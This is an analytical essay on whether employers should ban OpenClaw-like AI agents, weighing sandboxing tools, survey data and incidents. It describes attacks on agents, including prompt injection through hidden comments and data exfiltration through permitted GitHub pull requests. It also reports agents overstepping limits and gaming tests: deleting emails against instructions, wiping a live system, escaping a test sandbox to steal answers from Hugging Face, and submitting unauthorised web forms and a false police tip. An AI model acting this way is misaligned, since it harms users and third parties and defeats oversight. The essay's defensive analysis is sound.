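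Suppose the report takes an hour by hand, ten minutes with the agent on her laptop, and 25 minutes with the restricted agent. Over four weeks, the laptop version saves her 200 minutes and the restricted version 140. If IT staff spend two hours over the same period on updates, log reviews and rebuilding, the restricted version saves the university only 20 minutes overall. If five departments share the setup and maintenance still takes two hours, each department's share is 24 minutes and its net saving is almost two hours. It therefore makes more sense to meet the conditions through a shared service than to have each employee set up a restricted agent alone.

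A slightly stricter setup would keep the agent from doing its job. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a very similar task in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents. With a permissive policy, the agent leaked a planted secret in both runs of an attack and delivered a harmless report in both runs of an ordinary task. A strict policy that blocked the network stopped both leaks but also both deliveries, even though the agent had written the reports. Two runs of each is a tiny test, but the result is unsurprising, since the agent can't deliver anything without a network connection.

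Someone could also still deliberately mislead the restricted agent. If contractors can type comments into the repairs system and the export includes them, an instruction hidden in a comment could make the agent list a late job as finished. The coordinator would have to notice the error when she checks the draft.

### Whether the safe version is worth having

In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Ross McKerchar, chief information security officer at the security company Sophos, calls OpenClaw an interesting research project that people can run "safely" only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. He expects even adventurous organisations with deep expertise to struggle to secure it "while still retaining any productivity value".

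Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* explains why the two goals conflict. The technology consultancy restricts OpenClaw on systems it manages, and it bases its argument on what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three capabilities is likely to leak data. Access to a mailbox is enough to give an agent all three, because a mailbox contains strangers' messages and private information and can send mail.

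The restricted agent in the example is safer because it has no sensitive data and almost no way to send anything out. However, Thoughtworks argues that the most interesting uses need real data and real services, so sandboxing is enough for experiments but not for most valuable work.

TechRadar is more optimistic. It reports having seen developers run OpenClaw securely with isolated environments, limited credentials and active monitoring, and it recommends virtual machines for company pilots. This answers only half of McKerchar's objection, because TechRadar doesn't measure how much work those agents did. IMDA doesn't publish results from Grab's or Tencent's experiments either.

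*LivePI* (2026) tested a defence that reviews or blocks an agent's risky actions, with seven extra rules for sensitive resources such as the credentials of a cryptocurrency wallet. With those rules, none of the tested attacks succeeded. The defence interfered little with 123 ordinary OpenClaw tasks, including email, research and writing, partly because the extra rules didn't cover many of the tools those tasks used.

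McKerchar seems right about an assistant that runs the user's inbox, which is what most people wanted when they installed OpenClaw. But McKerchar's phrase "any productivity value" goes too far, because giving an agent a narrow job with harmless data, such as the repairs report, can still save time. IMDA accepts that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, and asks them to choose the risk deliberately rather than accept it through default settings they never looked at.

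### NemoClaw

Several developers have tried to build these limits into the software. The best known is NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which IMDA mentions as a more secure version of OpenClaw. When NemoClaw launched in March, according to VentureBeat (2026), a single command added NVIDIA's language models and OpenShell, which controls what each agent can access, to OpenClaw. NemoClaw has since become a collection of ready-made designs that also support other agents, such as Hermes.

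NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes controls that match much of IMDA's list. OpenShell blocks outgoing connections to addresses that aren't on an approved list and refers blocked requests to the operator. It can also restrict an address to one program. For example, the standard rule for GitHub lets only the program git connect to it. Keys for the model provider generally stay outside the sandbox.

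An approval lasts until somebody destroys and recreates the sandbox, so an operator who hastily approves requests gradually removes the protection. This is another reason for the regular rebuilds in Microsoft's guidance. NemoClaw also has a "Personal" setting that opens ordinary web connections to almost any address, which would be a poor choice for an office. NVIDIA warns that every permitted address is a possible route for a leak.

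Researchers at Lasso, an AI security company, demonstrated such leaks in May. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes two attacks. In the first, the agent installed software from an attacker's GitHub project, and a hidden script used the permitted GitHub programs to send files out of the sandbox in a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to shared code. In the second, a malicious package scheduled a job that looked for permitted ways out of the sandbox, and it rewrote the file that guides the agent's behaviour. Neither attack broke any of OpenShell's rules. Access to GitHub and outside packages could be blocked for an agent that needs neither, such as the one that writes the repairs report.

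Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, made the broadest comparison. They ran 406 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a slimmed-down variant with extra defences, using five language models. The attacks included malicious skills, poisoned memory, leaked credentials and instructions hidden in documents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

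| Language model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average of all five models | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

NemoClaw made very little difference, and the choice of model mattered far more. But this test probably understates what NemoClaw can do. Niu and colleagues simulated Gmail and other Google services on the same machine, so these leaks never had to pass OpenShell's network controls. They also counted a secret as leaked if it appeared in the agent's own reply or log, which no limit on outgoing traffic would prevent. They used a version of NemoClaw from March, and newer models have since replaced all five they tested. One of the paper's 17 authors works at NVIDIA, so the poor result is unlikely to reflect hostility to the company.

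SeClaw did better partly because it doesn't let users load plugins that come with skills. These plugins run as part of the gateway, and malicious ones succeeded every time on the other two platforms but never on SeClaw. SeClaw's defences didn't help every model, however. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions hidden in documents succeeded 58% of the time on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw.

Hardened software can still have flaws. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in NemoClaw to reach Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own computer, and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour. NVIDIA recommends Ollama for sensitive work because the data stays on the machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in August, and Canada's Cyber Centre, in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), told users to install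 updates for both NemoClaw and OpenShell.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that NemoClaw can reduce the damage from a malicious skill but can't prevent every harmful use of the agent's legitimate permissions. No update to the sandbox will change this, because NemoClaw doesn't separate instructions from data or track where information goes as the agent moves between tools.

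Thoughtworks' approach is to monitor agents and intervene when they behave strangely. *Nvidia unveils tools to keep rogue AI agents in check* (Nashrulla, 2026) reports that the platform NVIDIA launched on 28 September can also monitor agents and quarantine suspicious ones. To stop Lasso's first attack, such a system would have to recognise one malicious pull request among the many ordinary ones that programmers and their agents submit.

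## Whether a blanket ban reduces risk, and what it costs

A blanket ban prohibits a tool for everyone, whatever the task. Much of its appeal is that it is easy to introduce. An organisation can ban an agent by emailing all staff, but running one the way Microsoft and IMDA recommend requires spare machines, separate accounts and somebody to read the logs.

### What a ban does well

Rich Mogull, the Cloud Security Alliance analyst who advised security chiefs to prohibit OpenClaw, told CSO Online in February that the program's guardrails were new and unproven, and that researchers had already got around them. He said companies shouldn't allow it "at this point in time", which leaves open the possibility that his advice will change.

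Waiting to adopt OpenClaw had advantages. In February, according to CSO Online, the project had no formal process for security updates, and most users stayed on the version they first downloaded. Maor Dayan, a security researcher, found that people had quickly abandoned many copies, which kept running outdated code. A company that banned OpenClaw then and looked at it again in the autumn would have avoided that period and found a program that an outside firm had audited and a registry that screens its skills. But it would also have gone without the agent for half a year or more.

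A ban is also easy to follow, while advice to be careful requires employees to judge things they can't see. Jamieson O'Reilly showed this by uploading a test skill to ClawHub and inflating its download count to over 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill on the registry. Developers in seven countries then ran its commands on their own machines, and the average office worker would probably not have been more suspicious than they were.

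The best argument for a ban is that a company can quickly lift it but can't undo some losses, such as a stranger copying a customer file. Georgia Cooke, an analyst at ABI Research, told CSO Online that such leaks could lead to fines and lawsuits because they may breach privacy law or confidentiality agreements. An agent can also do damage without an attacker. TechTarget recounts how an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to an AI safety expert named Yue, despite an instruction to wait for confirmation. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

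This is a good reason to keep agents away from patients' records or a live payroll system, but it doesn't justify a blanket ban, which would also stop people from using an agent to sort a public list of seminar dates on a spare laptop.

A ban also stays in place until somebody reconsiders it. CloudOne Digital's directive has no review date, and a security chief has little incentive to set one. A chief who lifts the ban will get little credit if all goes well, but will be blamed if something leaks.

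### Do bans drive agents underground?

The fullest case against bans is Cowell's (2026) essay from Imperial College London, *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?* Cowell accepts that the security concerns are legitimate and that institutions may reasonably want rules in place before they permit widespread use. But he calls a blanket ban the absence of a strategy. He argues that people will use agents anyway, and that a banned technology "fragments into less-governed, harder-to-monitor variants".

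His evidence comes from China, where he says domestic clones appeared the same week as the restrictions. The timing doesn't support him, since some of those products came out before the restrictions became public. His argument could still be right about offices elsewhere, and others make it too. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* warns that staff may adopt the program whether or not security chiefs approve. Business of Tech (2026), a news service for companies that run other firms' IT, predicted that employees whose employer blocks OpenClaw will find another agent within a week. It also advised its readers to sell those employers an approved alternative.

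A ban can still reduce risk when some people secretly ignore it. In an invented example, 100 employees would openly run OpenClaw on their work laptops with the default settings without a ban, and each agent would carry a risk of 1. After a ban, 30 people continue in secret, and each hidden agent is twice as risky because nobody checks its settings and its owner will hesitate to report a problem. If the employer instead offers a restricted agent with its own accounts and a fifth of the original risk, 90 people accept it and ten keep their own in secret.

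| Policy | Agents in use | Risk of each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 open | 1 | 100 |
| Blanket ban | 30 hidden | 2 | 60 |
| Restricted service | 90 approved and 10 hidden | 0.2 approved, 2 hidden | 38 |

With these numbers, the ban is better than no rule unless a hidden agent is more than 3.3 times as risky as an open one. The restricted service is better still, but the ban would be the best option if fewer than 19 people ignored it. The employer can also impose the ban today, while the service may take months to build, and the table doesn't account for that advantage.

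The people who say bans don't work and the people who say they do are therefore disagreeing mostly about how many employees ignore them.

### What the surveys of unapproved use measured

People often quote figures from three companies in this argument, and all three sell products that such figures help to market. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, published *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) in June. Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling access to accounts, released its survey on 29 September, and most of the details here come from THE Journal's *Survey Identifies Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026). *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) describes the third company's figures, Token Security's count of OpenClaw among its own customers.

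| | PagerDuty | Delinea | Token Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,250 office workers outside IT and technology roles, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in the US, UK, Australia and Japan | 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees, at organisations with at least 500 staff, in eight countries | Token Security's customers |
| What the company measured | Whether people who had used AI for work had ever used a tool they believed company policy didn't allow | Whether organisations have a formal policy on the data AI may access, and whether they check access against it in real time | Whether a customer had any employees actively using OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot |
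| Result | 66% had | 99.7% have a policy, and about 51% check in real time | 22% of customers did |

TechRadar's headline presented PagerDuty's result as two-thirds of office workers "secretly using banned AI tools" (Udinmwen, 2026, *'Intentionally hide using AI'*). The 66% covers only people who had used AI for work, a limit that PagerDuty's press release (PagerDuty, 2026) also leaves out. The share of all office workers must be lower, unless all of them have used AI for work. Respondents also reported what they believed the policy to be, and "have used" includes people who tried a chatbot only once.

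The word "secretly" is the least accurate part. Of the people who had broken what they took to be the rules, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action, and 53% had received informal feedback, so their employers had evidently found out. Many respondents (39%) said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that they couldn't, but this suggests that the majority might ask permission if there were somebody to ask.

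However, 44% said they had used AI to get around the limits of company-approved tools. Providing an approved alternative probably reduces hidden use, but on this evidence won't end it, especially if the approved tool does noticeably less than the one people have at home. PagerDuty also found that 81% of respondents think leaders have different AI rules or have the rules applied to them differently. It would be hard to get staff to respect a ban on agents if they believed leaders were exempt.

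Almost every organisation in Delinea's survey had a formal policy, but only about half monitored what AI tools accessed as it happened, and only 19% could detect in real time that an agent had gone outside its permitted data. An unenforced ban has the same weakness. But many of these policies presumably allow agents rather than ban them, and Delinea surveyed only organisations that were using or testing AI, which excludes any that had banned it altogether.

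According to Delinea's headline, 87% of organisations "saw" an AI tool access sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year, but THE Journal reports that they had either experienced or suspected such an incident. Few organisations can detect one as it happens, so suspected incidents may account for much of the total.

Token Security's 22% figure is the only one of these results that concerns OpenClaw itself, and two other reports misstate it. Balilti writes that 22% of Token Security's customers had employees using the program. Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, reported this correctly on 29 January. Business of Tech changed it to about 22% of the employees at those companies. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* states in its summary that 22% of companies' OpenClaw installations are unauthorised.

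If Token Security had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each, its finding could be true with as few as 22 OpenClaw users among those 100,000 people, while Business of Tech's reading would give 22,000.

Token Security's researchers collected the data in January, before most of the year's bans existed. The company's web page is now dated 14 October 2026, so a reader could mistake the figure for a measure of how many people ignored those bans.

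For *AI Agents at Work 2026*, Okta, which sells login software, asked workers what they had shared with AI. Of those surveyed, 16% said they had shared login credentials and passwords, and 29% said they had shared confidential company documents. The question covered both chatbots and agents, as PagerDuty's and Delinea's questions did in effect, so we can't tell from the answers how many people had given a password to an agent that could log in with it.

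None of these four companies compared use before and after a ban, so none can say how many people kept using agents despite it, which is the most important number in the invented example (30 people). An employer could estimate this number by counting agents before announcing a ban and again three months later, using the same method. The count would have to include apps connected to work accounts as well as programs on laptops. Otherwise, an employee who moved an agent to a home computer would appear to have stopped using it.

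### Lost work and research

Cowell's other main objection is that bans hold back research. He says agents could speed up repetitive work such as reviewing literature, preparing datasets, keeping records of experiments and drafting code, and he expects researchers at universities that prohibit agents to fall behind their peers. He also says universities should teach students how the systems fail, because graduates will use agents in their jobs within a year or two.

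This is plausible, but Cowell gives no measurements of time saved or lost. How much researchers lose from a ban also depends on what else their university allows. Florida State's researchers can use Claude Code for much of the work on his list, so they would lose little from a ban on OpenClaw. Researchers would lose much more at a university that bans every agent, or one that makes exceptions only for research on AI, as Helsinki does.

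Teaching about agents doesn't require access to anyone's real mailbox. Students could learn more about prompt injection by attacking an agent that holds invented data than by connecting one to their own accounts. A university could run that class without lifting its ban on ordinary use.

Two of Cowell's historical comparisons are weaker than they look. He writes that universities worked out how to use Linux, so nobody there banned it. But Linux, unlike an agent, doesn't treat a sentence in an email as a possible instruction. He also compares agents to the internet, which research institutions met with hesitation and access restrictions in the early 1990s. Those restrictions evidently didn't keep universities offline for long, so the comparison suggests that an early ban delays adoption by a few months or years and then ends.

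Cowell's essay relies heavily on Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who called OpenClaw "probably the single most important release of software" ever and said every organisation needs a strategy for it. This is probably at least partly marketing hyperbole, since NVIDIA sells the chips that language models run on, though Cowell insists it isn't. Cowell also recommends NVIDIA's NemoClaw as the answer to the security problem, days after its launch and well before researchers showed how data could leak from it.

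Cowell's proposal is moderate. He wants approved environments for research with clear limits on data, someone accountable for what an agent does, and checks on its output. The Wuhan university's approval rule comes close to that, and so would a ban with a quick and generous procedure for exceptions. Cowell and a cautious IT department disagree mainly about what people should do in the months before those environments exist.

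Restrictions may also lead employees to leave. In PagerDuty's survey, 77% of respondents thought their company's AI rules limited their professional growth, and 75% said they would be likely to look for a job that offered better training in AI skills. Most people who say in a survey that they might look for a new job don't leave, but the complaint is common enough that employers will probably hear it. The employees most eager to try agents may also be the ones employers most want to keep.

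### Rules that name one product

A ban on OpenClaw doesn't cover the products that have since copied it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that by late March, Anthropic had released Claude Cowork and a feature called Dispatch, which lets people start Cowork tasks from a phone. Perplexity had previewed an agent for Macs with access to local files, and the data company Snowflake had released one for office tasks. An employee could have switched to any of these without breaking a ban on OpenClaw.

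Even an ordinary chatbot account may now have much of the same access. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Claude's connectors let it work directly with Slack, GitHub and Google Drive, and that most employees who turn them on just want Claude to work with the tools they already use and aren't thinking about permissions.

The usual reply is that these products are safer than OpenClaw, and they may well be. Gael Breton, who runs a marketing business, called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and put both its abilities and its improvement in security at 90%, though these figures shouldn't be taken literally. CSO Online more cautiously says that agents from large vendors usually do less, have tighter guardrails and get reasonable testing, so their worst problems may take longer to appear. Many still rely on skills written by strangers. Researchers in China, Australia and Singapore examined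 more than 42,000 skills for several agent platforms and found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so a skill that has one isn't necessarily malicious.

Everyone understands a ban on a named program, and security staff know what to search for. Helsinki kept these advantages by naming several programs as examples of a wider class. But if a rule covers everything that reads files and acts for the user, it soon covers the web browser, as Gartner's advice on AI browsers did, and staff will stop taking it seriously.

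### Are approved agents safer?

Opponents of bans generally want employers to supply approved agents instead. Axios reported two incidents with such agents. In one, an in-house agent at Meta, similar to OpenClaw, posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information they weren't supposed to see. Meta confirmed the unapproved post and said there was no evidence that any employee had looked at the data.

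Axios, citing the Financial Times, reports that an agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, deleted and recreated a live system after a person set its permissions incorrectly. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Axios does not include a response from Amazon.

A ban on OpenClaw would have prevented neither incident, and the two incidents show that approval can fail in different ways. Narrower permissions would probably have stopped the agent at Amazon but might not have helped at Meta, where the agent only wrote a post and a person acted on it. An employer that lets agents write to staff may need to label those messages as agent-written, so that readers check the advice before acting on it.

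Two incidents at large companies don't establish a rate. Surveys suggest that approved agents often overstep, though this evidence also comes from people with products to sell. Ben Kliger, head of the security company Zenity, said in a Cloud Security Alliance announcement of a study that agents routinely exceed their permitted scope at nine in ten organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that employers should expect this and design their controls for it. Scope violations range from sending out confidential data to opening a folder the task didn't require, so that figure could include many trivial cases.

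Delinea's results help explain why this happens. Half of the IT leaders said their organisations limit an agent's access to whatever the employee can already reach. Someone who has worked in four departments over ten years may still have access to files from all of them, and so would the agent. Many agents' credentials also stay active until an audit, according to 42% of the leaders. An approved agent with that much access is about as dangerous as OpenClaw on its default settings, although its supplier is better known.

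Approval should make the most difference after something goes wrong, because the employer knows that an approved agent exists, who is responsible for it and which credentials to cancel. It may know none of this about a hidden agent. Incident counts can't show whether approved or hidden agents are safer, because companies notice and sometimes disclose what their approved agents do, while a leak through a secret copy of OpenClaw may never be discovered.

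### How OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own agents

The companies that build the models have also lost control of their agents, mainly during tests. In July, OpenAI's models were attempting a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment when they found a way onto the internet. They broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained answers to the test. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were pursuing the test's goal.

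According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI tightened its test environment and said this would slow its research while it fixed the flaws. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most advanced models for two weeks. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Under its new monitoring, a critical alert that staff leave unresolved for 30 minutes can force another pause.

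After Anthropic found three incidents involving its own models in cybersecurity exercises, it responded with several measures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of them, a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find that models had exploited badly configured sandboxes. If Anthropic's own engineers set up some sandboxes incorrectly, a university IT department probably will too.

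These tests differ a lot from office work because the models were instructed to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for attacks, but it is less reassuring about smaller violations, because in October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, from internal use as well as tests.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched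 the description. Anthropic rated these incidents as less severe than the earlier ones. But an agent submitting a form it should have left alone is much closer to what could go wrong in a university office than an agent breaking into another company.

Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

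Both developers therefore used prohibitions, at short notice and before they had better controls ready, much as Mogull had advised other companies to do. But they prohibited only particular activities. Anthropic removed live web access from models under evaluation, and OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks. Neither company told its staff to stop using agents. A university could similarly bar every agent from sending messages or submitting forms under a staff login, but let staff use agents to sort public files on a separate machine. This rule would take longer to explain than "don't install OpenClaw", and someone would have to enforce it in the mail system and on the websites where staff log in.
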